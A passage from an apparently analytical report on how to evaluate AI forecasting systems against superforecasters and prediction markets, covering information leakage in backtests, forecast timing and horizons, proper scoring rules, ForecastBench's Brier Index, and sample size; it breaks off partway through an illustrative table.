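The models could also search the live web. Before they saw a page, a separate AI reviewer judged whether its text dated from before 1 July. The reviewer saw neither the question nor the answer, so it couldn't favour pages that pointed to the right outcome. A rival system, Agentic Time Machine, shows its filter the answer. In one case the filter withheld a legitimate prediction about award nominations because the prediction had come true.

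The reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 search results. To check its work, the researchers had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more effort. The second review found information from after the cutoff in 14 pages that the first had let through, which is under 0.5%. DeepSeek's model drew about 250 results per question, counting repeats, so at that rate roughly one result per question would contain such information. The second review may also have missed the same kinds of leaks as the first.

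A better safeguard is the comparison between search tools, which puts a limit on how much the web search could have leaked.

| Information available to GPT-6 Astra | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.209 |
| Archive only | 0.180 |
| Archive and screened web | 0.173 |

Most of the improvement came from the archive. The web search added only 0.007, so leaks could account for at most that much. Future backtests should include the same comparison.

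However, it cannot detect what the models learned in training. Seven of the eight models came out after 1 July, and the developer of Claude Opus 5.5 gives its cutoff as June. Wang and colleagues argue that none of the models knew the outcomes, because the best score without search was only about 0.20. That score rules out widespread knowledge of the answers, but a few could still have leaked, since knowing 5% of the outcomes would improve a model's score by only about 0.01.

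Some of the questions also contain hints that give an advantage to a model that knows its own name. One was whether the Chinese model Kimi K3 would come out by the end of July, and Kimi K3 was among the models tested. The paper's example of a Polymarket question is whether GPT-6 would come out by 30 September, and two GPT-6 models were tested.

The questions also needed an outcome by mid-September, although some had deadlines as late as the end of the year. An answer known months before the deadline is usually Yes, so these questions have the same flaw as the one about the Queen. The paper also acknowledges that the AI agents could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions.

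Six of the eight models scored close to the market price on 54 questions linked to Polymarket, and the best three scored slightly above it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because half of the 33 markets that supplied questions had less than about $10,000 in trades, and 19 of the other 21 questions had slightly different rules from the contract they were compared with.

### What live tests cost in time

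A live test avoids all of these leaks, because nobody knows the answers yet, but it is slow. Wang and colleagues' questions had a median of 62 days left to run, and the last outcomes arrived 11 weeks after the forecast date. Their backtest can get through a set of that size in about three hours, judging by its speed in the final runs.

ForecastBench has a 50-day wait for a place on its main leaderboard, so a developer who tried ten changes one after another would need more than 16 months. Running the versions side by side would save time, but the developer couldn't use the results of one to design the next.

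FutureSearch therefore develops its bot on resolved questions and treats live tournaments as the real test. This is sensible because a developer who keeps the best of many versions on the same backtest partly selects for luck and any leaks, and new questions expose both. FutureSearch reports that its bot was first of 163 in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament at the time of writing, which is better evidence than any score on its own benchmark.

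### Beyond the pool

Even a flawless live test measures skill only on the kinds of question it contains. Conditional questions are an important kind because they are closer to what governments and companies need to know. An example is "How likely is a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election?" rather than "Will the stock market crash?"

Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, about a year before his November 2026 essay, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully grasp the idea. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. They think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but would not guess how it compares with an average intelligent person. A new benchmark should give a better answer within months. Until then, results on ordinary questions are weak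 evidence of how well AI handles conditional ones.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. Suppose a system gives a 10% chance of a crash if the Democrats win and 6% if the Republicans do. Only one party will win, so only one forecast can be scored. But a voter or investor cares about the four-point difference, which no single election can test.

ForecastBench's original design could measure this using pairs of ordinary questions. AI systems had to give the probability of every combination of answers. If a system puts the chance of a Democratic win at 50% and the chance of both a Democratic win and a crash at 5%, its forecasts imply a 10% chance of a crash given a Democratic win. Half of the first 1,000 questions were combinations like this. To save money, Karger and colleagues gave none of them to people, so there was no human score to compare with.

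A change of subject can matter as much as a change of format. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. One such miss proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that their skill on other subjects doesn't fully carry over to questions about AI.

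### A rule for choosing questions

An evaluator should describe the pool of candidate questions, publish the rule for sampling from it, and draw the questions at random before anyone forecasts. The description should list the sources, subjects and filters, and the share of questions whose answers are already nearly certain from a market price or a base rate. People and AI systems should answer the same questions. The evaluator should keep every drawn question in the sample and score it only after enough time has passed for any of its possible answers to become known.

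Random sampling cannot make up for a pool of questions that doesn't suit the claim being tested. Good Judgment wants public and private decision-makers to nominate the topics, which would suit a claim that AI can replace those decision-makers' human advisers. A claim about forecasting in general needs a broader pool, with separate results for each kind of question.

The test should be live wherever possible. If waiting is impractical, the evaluator should use models released before the forecast date and an archive captured before it, leave out questions whose early resolution gives away the answer, and report scores with and without search. The evaluator should then confirm the result on new questions before anyone calls the system superhuman.

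## Time horizons and the timing of forecasts

Comparing two forecasters on the same question is unfair if they answer on different dates. In the 2026 Kansas Senate race, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance on 26 October and 55% on 2 November, while Polymarket's price rose from 38% to 53% over the same period. The superforecasters were more accurate on both dates, but an evaluator who compared their October forecast with the November price would have found the market more accurate.

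The choice of date also matters when the AI and the baseline forecast on the same day, because some forecasters do better long before the outcome and others do better shortly before it.

### The Iowa market early and late in the campaign

Berg and colleagues found that the Iowa market clearly beat raw polls in every election when the vote was more than 100 days away. But Erikson and Wlezien found that the market did worst against adjusted polls in those same early months, and caught up only near the end of the campaign.

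Both results are possible because early poll leads shrink the most. A raw poll is therefore an easy baseline to beat early in the campaign, when adjusting it also helps most.

The market's early weakness is surprising, because traders have the most to anticipate when the election is far away. More than 90 days out, prices varied widely around the poll-based forecasts, as if traders could see changes coming that the polls could not yet show, but the results suggest they were often wrong. In the last 30 days, prices moved into line with the polls.

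The winner-take-all market was slower still. More than 90 days before the election, its prices stayed near 50–50 however lopsided the polls were. They moved most of the way to the probabilities implied by the polls only in the last month. This may be partly because early traders have to tie up their money for longest. Rothschild's corrected Intrade prices did best early in the 2008 campaign, so markets are not always weak early on. The right correction may also differ by horizon.

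### What ten days of news are worth

ForecastBench's frozen price is ten days older than its due-date price. In *The copier line*'s data, those ten days of news and trading improved the Brier score from 0.0843 to 0.0767 (by 0.0076, or 9%). The table compares that improvement with some of the margins that claims about AI are based on.

| Comparison | Difference in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Cassi's lead over the market, minus the superforecasters' lead | 0.0047 |
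| **Market price after ten more days** | **0.0076** |
| Superforecasters ahead of the market | 0.0173 |
| Cassi's system ahead of the market | 0.0220 |
| Superforecasters ahead of the best language model in 2024 | 0.026 |

Ten extra days would be enough to reverse the order of Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions, but not to reverse the 2024 result. The 0.0076 improvement from ten days is an average over a pool of questions, half of which were nearly settled. If the prices of those questions barely changed, ten days improved scores on the rest by about 0.015.

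Timing may explain some of Cassi's lead. Karger and colleagues gave the superforecasters nine days in July 2024, but AI teams receive their questions 24 hours before forecasts are due. ForecastBench compares both with the market price on the due date. If a superforecaster's final answer was typically four days old by then, and each day of news improved forecasts equally, the delay accounts for about 0.003 of the 0.0047 lead, or roughly two-thirds. The same delay makes the 2024 result more convincing, because the superforecasters beat the language models despite having older news.

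In FutureEval, any Pro who didn't update before a question closed had older news than the bots. If late news moves the bots' forecast from 60% to 61% and the event then happens, their score on that question improves by 100 × ln(0.61/0.60), or about 1.7 points. That is more than the Pros' average lead in spring (1.25 points) or summer (0.26, according to Wilson).

### Dating a forecast by when people could use it

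Erikson and Wlezien faced a similar problem because their data gave the dates of each poll's interviews but not of its publication. They used a two-day lag, so they compared a poll that finished on Monday with Wednesday's closing price. If no new poll was due that day, they used the most recent earlier one.

The lag puts the polls at a slight disadvantage, because traders have two more days of news than the people who answered the poll. But it reflects the polling that someone could have looked up on Wednesday. Berg and colleagues used no lag, so their comparison tests whether traders could anticipate a poll they had not yet seen.

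The same rule should apply to AI systems. If a system starts its research at nine o'clock and delivers a forecast at eleven, the evaluator should compare the forecast with the market price at eleven. Using the nine o'clock price would treat the forecast as if it had been made two hours earlier than it was.

### One forecast or continuous updating

A single forecast tests how well someone judges the evidence available on one date. Continuous updating also tests whether they notice news quickly and avoid overreacting to it. In FutureEval, Metaculus scores only the forecast in place when a question closes, whereas its usual peer score compares forecasters with one another over the whole life of the question.

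Averaging raw Brier scores over time rewards forecasters who join late, when questions are usually easier. Suppose a question runs for ten weeks and resolves Yes. The crowd gives it 60% for the first five weeks and 90% for the last five. One forecaster takes part from the start, and another joins halfway through and copies the crowd.

| Forecaster | Weeks 1–5 | Weeks 6–10 | Brier score while active | Improvement on the crowd over ten weeks |
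|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 60% | 90% | 0.085 | 0 |
| Early forecaster | 70% | 92% | 0.048 | 0.037 |
| Late copier | – | 90% | 0.010 | 0 |

The copier has the best Brier score but has added nothing. The last column corrects for this by comparing each forecast with the crowd's on the same day, counting days before the forecaster joined as zero, and averaging over all ten weeks. Averaging over active days alone would let someone join for a single day, when the crowd had missed an announcement, and keep that day's large gain as their average.

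Even a fair average over time favours the forecaster who checks the news most often. A bot that runs every hour could beat an expert who looks once a week, even if the bot's judgement is no better. This is a real advantage for a client who needs up-to-date forecasts. An evaluator who wants to measure judgement separately should also score both sides at a few fixed moments.

### Long and short questions differ in kind

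A difference in accuracy between questions that resolve in a week and questions that resolve in six months may not be due to the horizon, because the two sets usually cover different subjects. Suppose the invented system from the previous section beats experts by 0.04 on data questions and trails them by 0.04 on politics at every horizon. Suppose also that 70% of the one-week questions are about data and the rest are about politics, while the six-month questions have the reverse mix. The system then leads experts by 0.016 on the one-week questions and trails them by 0.016 on the six-month ones, even though the horizon has no effect on either gap.

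In the Iowa data, the 1988 vote-share market opened 159 days before the election, while the averages for the other years start at 192 days. The market's average error on the earliest dates therefore leaves out 1988, one of its two worst years.

ForecastBench keeps the subject constant by giving each dataset question up to eight resolution dates. But each date has its own outcome, and a later outcome can be easier to predict, as with the January temperature at Abbeville. A better way to measure the effect of the horizon is to keep the outcome fixed and ask the same question on several dates.

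### AI models against the market at five dates

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) asked ten AI models about each of 150 Kalshi markets at five points between the market's opening and its close. The markets covered politics, sport, economics, science and finance, and half of them ran for about three months or longer. At each point, the models could search for web pages from before that date but could not see the market price.

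The results are skill scores:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A score of zero means the model was as accurate as the market price on that date. A positive score means it was more accurate, and −1 means it had twice the market's error. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | 1% of market's life | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
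| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, but all ten were far behind it just before it closed. A single score for all five dates would have hidden this change. Claude's score across all five was −0.068, from which a reader might conclude that it was slightly worse than the market throughout.

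Claude's late skill scores look worse than they are because they are relative to the market's error, which is small by then. If the market's Brier score is 0.20 at the start and 0.04 at the end, for example, Claude's skill scores mean that its Brier score is 0.033 better than the market's at the start and 0.033 worse at the end.

The early scores may look better than they should. Lee and colleagues suggest that few people have traded by then, so a model can use public information that the price doesn't yet reflect. Some of these markets attracted less than $10,000 in trades in total, so an opening price might reflect the views of only a handful of people. Beating that price is weak evidence that a model could beat experts on the same day.

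Leakage is another possible explanation. Lee and colleagues kept only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. But the longest market ran for 337 days, so its first forecast was dated months before that cutoff. A model's training data could therefore include news from after the forecast date. This advantage would shrink as the market approached its close, producing the same pattern as the table. At the opening, GPT-5.2 scored +0.125 without web search and +0.085 with it. The score without search could reflect good judgment when market prices were weak, or it could reflect leakage.

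Seven of the ten models beat the market when its price was between 40% and 60%, but all ten lost badly when it was below 10% or above 90%. Prices usually move towards 0 or 100% as a market nears its close, so part of the late decline may come from nearly settled questions. Splitting the results by both date and price would help separate the effects of timing and certainty. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, and one unusual batch of opening prices would affect all ten models.

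*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in live forecasts, where the models' training data could not contain later news. The researchers gave AI models the current Kalshi price and a shared set of news sources at several times before each event resolved. Several leading models were more accurate than the market well in advance, but the market overtook them near the end as traders reacted faster to news. About three-quarters of the events were in sports. Markets that open shortly before a game cannot supply forecasts from long before it, so the early and late forecasts probably covered different mixes of questions.

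Yang and colleagues' main results exclude forecasts made in the last three hours, because these mostly test access to breaking news. On the remaining forecasts, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. The exclusion makes sense for comparing models that share the same news sources. But it also removes the hours when the market was strongest, so the near-tie applies only to forecasts made more than three hours ahead.

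### The horizons tested so far

Neither study compared the models with human experts at each date. The contests that do include experts cover short horizons. FutureEval's spring questions opened between January and April 2026 and resolved by the end of May, so all ran for less than five months. Good Judgment rightly objects that such short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude.

ForecastBench collects forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the human and AI scores that Karger and colleagues published cover only 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. The superforecasters' one-year forecasts came due in July 2025. Their three-year forecasts will come due in July 2027, and their ten-year forecasts in 2034.

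The newest AI systems have much shorter records. Cassi's entry is dated 10 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity 67 days later. If the entry made its first forecasts on that date, only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have come due by the announcement. The superforecasters' record includes forecasts with horizons of at least six months. If AI systems do worse relative to experts at longer horizons, ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty will make them look better than they are.

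Nobody yet knows whether results on short-horizon questions carry over to longer ones. At one year and beyond, the latest news matters less, and forecasters rely more on base rates and on their understanding of how institutions change. That could favour experts or a model that has read more history than any person. Alexander does not specify a horizon for the claim about top human performance, but most of the evidence for it comes from questions that resolve within months.

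A forecast can be fully tested only when its question resolves, and by the time a five-year forecast resolves, the system that made it will be obsolete. ForecastBench's original rules offered a partial substitute by scoring forecasts on unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast. This shows early whether a forecaster anticipated a shift in the crowd's forecast, but it treats the crowd as correct.

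An evaluator should record when each forecast became available and compare only forecasts that were available at the same time. To show how accuracy changes with time, the evaluator should ask the same questions on several dates. Results should be reported separately for each horizon, with a baseline from the same date. No claim should extend beyond the longest horizon tested. For the AI systems of 2026, direct comparisons with experts support claims about forecasts a few months ahead, but not a year ahead.

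## Scoring rules and leaderboard scores

The choice of score can change which of two forecasters ranks higher, even when they answer the same questions on the same dates. Suppose ten events each have a true chance of 70%, and seven of them happen. One forecaster gives 70% to all ten and another gives 100% to all ten. The second has the smaller average distance from the outcome (0.30 against 0.42), but the first has the better Brier score (0.21 against 0.30, where lower is better). Average distance is the flawed score here, because it rewards the second forecaster for being certain without good reason.

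### Why the Brier score is proper and absolute error is not

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer does worse. To check the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has chance p but states f. The score is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

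p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the last term depends on f. It is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The absolute error is the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Its expected value is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + (1 − 2p)f

The expected error is a straight line in f, so it is always lowest at f = 0 or f = 1. If p is 0.7, the expected error is 0.42 for someone who states 70% and 0.30 for someone who states 100%. Forecasters who know they will be scored this way therefore do best by rounding every probability to 0% or 100%.

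The simplest score most people would think of is the probability given to what happened. It has the same flaw as the absolute error, because it equals one minus that error. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecast of 17% averages 0.72, where higher is better, and a forecast of 5% averages 0.80.

### The Iowa winner-take-all result again

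Erikson and Wlezien found that the polls beat the Iowa market's winner-take-all prices by 0.26 to 0.41 on absolute error. The poll forecasts were much closer to 0 or 1, so absolute error favoured them.

Suppose the market price is exactly right at 70% and the polls exaggerate the chance to 90%. The polls still have the lower expected absolute error, at 0.34 against the market's 0.42. Their expected Brier score is worse, at 0.25 against 0.21. Like absolute error, counting the days on which each forecast was closer to the outcome rewards exaggeration, because the polls would be closer every time the favourite won.

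The published averages show whether the polls or the market had the better Brier score in only one of the four elections, 1996. Squaring an error between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the polls' average squared error that year was at most about 0.08. The average of squared errors is also never less than the square of the average error, so the market's was at least 0.29², or about 0.084. The polls therefore almost certainly had the better Brier score, and probably by far more than the gap between these bounds, since they could have reached 0.08 only by giving Bill Clinton either 0% or 100% every day. For 1992, 2000 and 2004, the averages are consistent with either one scoring better.

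The trading test does not depend on absolute error. Erikson and Wlezien's hypothetical trader paid about 76 cents per contract. If the market's prices had been right, the trader would have won about 76% of the time and broken even, however extreme the poll forecasts were. The trader won 87% of the time, which is evidence that the prices were too close to 50 cents, though it comes from only four elections.

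The vote-share result also holds, because absolute error is a fair way to compare the adjusted polls, which missed by 2.13 points on average, with the market, which missed by 2.41. A forecaster minimizes expected absolute error by stating the median of the outcomes they think possible. The median is a sensible central forecast of a vote share, but for a yes-or-no event it is either 0 or 1, so absolute error fails there.

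Rothschild pointed out in 2009 that under absolute error, moving a forecast from 90% to 95% gains as much as moving it from 70% to 75%, so a strategic forecaster would state 100% for any candidate they thought more than 50% likely to win. Under squared error, if the candidate wins, the first move improves the score by 0.0075 and the second by 0.0275. Rothschild used squared error for the main comparison and put the absolute errors in a supplement, so the flaw in absolute error does not affect the finding that corrected Intrade prices did best in 2008.

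### Brier and logarithmic scores on rare events

Forecasters get their best expected score under any proper scoring rule by reporting their honest probabilities, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalise each mistake. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero and any other forecast scores below zero. The table shows how much each of three mistakes worsens a forecaster's expected score compared with an honest forecaster's.

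| True chance | Stated chance | Cost in Brier score | Cost in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

The Brier score penalizes a 60% forecast for an even chance over 120 times as heavily as a 1% forecast for a 0.1% chance. The logarithmic score penalizes it about three times as heavily. An insurer who priced a flood risk at 0.1% when it was really 1% would soon go bankrupt, so the logarithmic score is the better guide to forecasts of rare events.

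The drawback of the logarithmic score is that one confident mistake can outweigh all of a forecaster's other predictions. Metaculus points out that a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

Wrongly resolved questions make this worse. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decides the outcomes. They also work through a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and a fraction η of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round. A forecaster who knows every true probability can then improve the average logarithmic score by never going closer to 0% or 100% than

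t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

If 2% of outcomes are wrong, t is 3.8%, so the forecaster should state 3.8% even for an event with a true chance of 1%. Wrong outcomes also distort the Brier score, but much less, because no single forecast can score worse than 1.

The choice of score can matter in a close contest between AI systems, because developers can train a model on a particular score. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models with five different proper scores. The models trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores each did best on the score used to train them. The models differed less in overall accuracy than in calibration and in how they used probabilities, so the choice of score is unlikely to reverse a large lead.

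### Percentage correct and calibration

Percentage correct counts a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. It treats 51% and 99% alike, so it gives forecasters no reason to state their real probability. Paleka and colleagues accept it as a sanity check but not as the main measure for yes-or-no questions. It is least informative about rare events. For example, someone who predicts every year that there will be no earthquake above magnitude 9.3 will nearly always be right.

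Comparing forecasters by percentage correct also leaves out most of the evidence. In Rothschild's data, FiveThirtyEight and Intrade were on opposite sides of 50% in only 25 of 1,156 forecasts, and those came from a few races. The other 98% of forecasts could not affect which had the higher percentage correct.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, as the daily rain forecast for New York showed, and a more useful forecast can even be worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 1% of the cardinals become pope, but gives no information about who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to everyone else, and one of the five wins. This forecast is much more useful but worse calibrated,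 because 20% of the candidates given a 10% chance become pope.

The Brier score can be split to show both effects:

Brier score = base-rate score + calibration error − discrimination

Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The base-rate score here is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
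|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Five front-runners | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0085 |

The second forecaster gains more from discrimination than they lose from poor calibration. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, caution that the usual formulas for decomposing the Brier score suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. These formulas do not readily carry over to tournaments that mix topics and horizons, weight forecasts unequally and let people update their forecasts.

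Calibration is still worth reporting. Wang and colleagues note that a forecaster can distinguish Yes from No outcomes well and get a good Brier score while being overconfident, and that this overconfidence misleads anyone who has to weigh a probability against costs. FiveThirtyEight was underconfident in 2008. Only 7% of its forecasts between 80% and 90% were for candidates who lost, about half the share those probabilities implied.

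### What a proper score leaves unsolved

Paleka and colleagues also object to average Brier scores on mixed questions. Suppose half the questions on a test concern events with a 50% chance and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the other questions scores 0.125. Another who says 5% for every rare event but scores 0.15 rather than 0.25 on the other questions averages about 0.10, and looks better. Compared with forecasting these base rates, perfect foresight improves the Brier score by an average of 0.0475 per question on the rare events, 19% of the improvement possible on the 50% questions. With the logarithmic score the figure is 29%, which reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. Reporting the two kinds of question separately avoids it.

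A proper score can also fail to encourage honesty when only the winner gets attention or money. In another of their examples, a hidden coin toss decides whether all the later tosses will favour heads or tails by two to one. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and expects a logarithmic score of −0.69 per toss. Someone who always gives heads a two-thirds chance expects −0.64 if the tosses favour heads and −0.87 if they favour tails, an average of about −0.75. The honest forecaster has the best expected score, but if one rival bets on heads this way and another on tails, one of them will almost certainly win a long contest.

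A single election can affect the outcomes of many forecasting questions. A system that assumed a winner of the 2024 presidential election in advance, and based its forecasts of American politics in 2025 on that assumption, had about an even chance of looking brilliant. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible.

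Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, criticized Metaculus tournaments for encouraging people to distort their probabilities to win one of the few prizes. They also said that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, Good Judgment's public site, was not proper. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total score, which it calls "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. Squaring still rewards risk, since an equal chance of 10 or 30 points has an average square of 500, compared with 400 for a certain 20. With many independent questions, though, luck mostly averages out, so there is less to gain by gambling.

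### Scores relative to other forecasts

Raw scores usually depend far more on the difficulty of the questions than on the forecaster's skill. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (November 2026) compared seven language models and attributed 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores on its main question set to the question and 0.5% to the model.

The skill scores in *TimeSeek* adjust for question difficulty by dividing a system's score by the market price's score, but any forecast of the same questions can serve as the reference. If a system scores 0.12 and a forecast that always states the base rate scores 0.16, the skill score is 1 − 0.12/0.16 = 0.25, which means the system's error is a quarter lower. The base rate should come from earlier data, because one calculated from the test's own outcomes gives the reference the benefit of hindsight.

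The evaluator should average the forecaster's scores and the reference's scores separately before dividing. Dividing question by question makes the result improper. Suppose the reference forecast is 10% and a forecaster believes 30%. The reference's score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so dividing by it gives errors 81 times as much weight when the event doesn't happen. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by answering about 0.5% instead of 30%.

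Subtracting the reference's score avoids this problem, because the forecaster cannot change the number being subtracted. One of two accuracy measures that *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) fixed in advance is the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by different people.

Metaculus' peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's on that question. If three people give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens, their peer scores are 49, 6 and −55. The scores always add up to zero, so they depend on who else takes part. If a fourth person joins and gives 10%, the first person's score rises to 102 with the same forecast. A peer score of 20 among bots therefore cannot be compared with one of 20 among experts. The head-to-head score in Metaculus' contest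 between bots and Pros avoids this ambiguity because it measures each side only against the other.

A forecaster's rank also depends on how the platform combines scores across questions. When Metaculus tried ranking people by average peer score, the top places went to lucky users who had answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. FutureEval's individual rankings sum scores instead, which rewards people for answering more questions.

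Averaging over time can also make a proper score reward dishonest forecasts. The question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes early but No only at the end. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the resolution date, forecasters could raise their expected scores by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring each day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero.

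### ForecastBench's adjusted score and index

ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty because, as Bastani and colleagues explain, ordinary Brier scores worked only while everyone answered the same questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

For market questions, difficulty is the squared error of the market price. For dataset questions, it comes from the regression described earlier. If the average difficulty is 0.15, a score of 0.20 on a question with a difficulty of 0.25 becomes 0.10, and a score of 0.12 on a question with a difficulty of 0.05 becomes 0.22. The second forecast has the better raw score but ranks behind the first after the adjustment.

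Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger explain the method in *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*. They subtract the market's error in full so that a forecaster can rank above the market only by outperforming it. They also ran simulations in which they knew each forecaster's true skill, and measured how well different scores recovered the true ranking. *The copier line* reports the rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

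| Score | Correlation with true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute skill score | 0.78 |
| Ordinary Brier score | 0.64 |

The peer score probably does worse because its reference changes with the set of forecasters on each question. The simulations sensibly tested the method's main weakness by including cases where the questions that were hard for markets differed from those that were hard for forecasters. But they can't measure how often such mismatches occur on the real benchmark.

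In early 2026 the institute began publishing the results as the index described earlier, which it calls the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted score)

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argue that few people can judge whether 0.086 is a good Brier score, because its units are squared probabilities. On the index, 0.086 becomes about 70.6, the same result a forecaster would get by giving 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. An index of 70.6 does not mean that 70.6% of the forecasts were right. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to the rest would always be on the right side of 50% but have an index of only 51.

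The post first described the index as strictly proper. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected it on 5 March 2026. For a single question, the square root undoes the squaring and leaves 100 × (1 − |f − o|), which is absolute error again. The problem shrinks as questions are added. With ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the best answer is already very close to 70%. Adding questions helps less when their outcomes are dependent. If all the outcomes were certain to be the same, ten questions would behave like one and the best answer would be 100%.

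The index changes the apparent size of gaps but not the rankings, because ForecastBench averages the scores before taking the square root. Improving the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 points to the index, while improving it from 0.09 to 0.08 adds 1.7. Switching to the new scale also moved the institute's projected date for AI to match superforecasters from March to May 2027, with no new forecasts, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

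### How an unchanged forecast lost 4.7 points

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and their lead over the market price has stayed at 0.0173. Yet *The copier line* found that their published index for market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026.

The cause is the average difficulty that the formula adds back. ForecastBench recalculates that average as more questions resolve, and the later questions were harder for the market.

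| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market price's average squared error | 0.0561 | 0.0768 |
| Superforecasters' score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Adjusted score | 0.0388 | 0.0595 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

As the market's average error rose by 37%, the superforecasters' index fell. Their margin over a copy of the due-date price also shrank, from 4.0 index points to 3.3, because the same difference in Brier score is worth fewer points when scores are worse.

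This can mislead anyone who compares figures from different months. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, Cassi AI's system scored 76.6. Comparing that with April's 80.3 would suggest that the superforecasters were 3.7 points ahead, but on the August scale they were one point behind. A chart that spans 4 March 2026 can contain an even larger error, because the leaderboard file switched from Brier scores to the index on that date without changing its column names.

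*The copier line* recommends quoting the adjusted difference from the market, here −0.0173, which stays the same when other questions resolve. ForecastBench could also fix the average difficulty at one date and use it for every later index.

### Fixing the score before the outcomes

Before any question resolves, an evaluator should choose a strictly proper score and publish its formula, the reference forecast and the rule for missing answers. The Brier score is a good choice for most yes-or-no questions. If rare events matter most, the logarithmic score is better, with the same limits on extreme forecasts applied to everyone from the start.

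Results should include both the raw score and the score relative to the reference on the same questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), for example, reports each AI forecasting system's average Brier score both as is and after subtracting the average score of all systems on each question. A leaderboard that converts these scores to an index should date the index and keep the original scores available.

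Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. The second proper score is a useful check on the first. If an AI system beats experts on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score, it's probably because a few of its confident forecasts were wrong. The evaluator should then publish both results and identify the questions responsible.

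## Sample size, dependence and claims of parity

Even with a well-chosen score, an AI system can beat a team of experts by luck. To judge how likely that is, an evaluator needs to know how much the gap between their scores varies from question to question, and how many separate events the questions cover.

### Comparing forecasters question by question

The table gives invented Brier scores for an AI system and a team of experts on the same five questions.

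| Question | AI system | Experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.30 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
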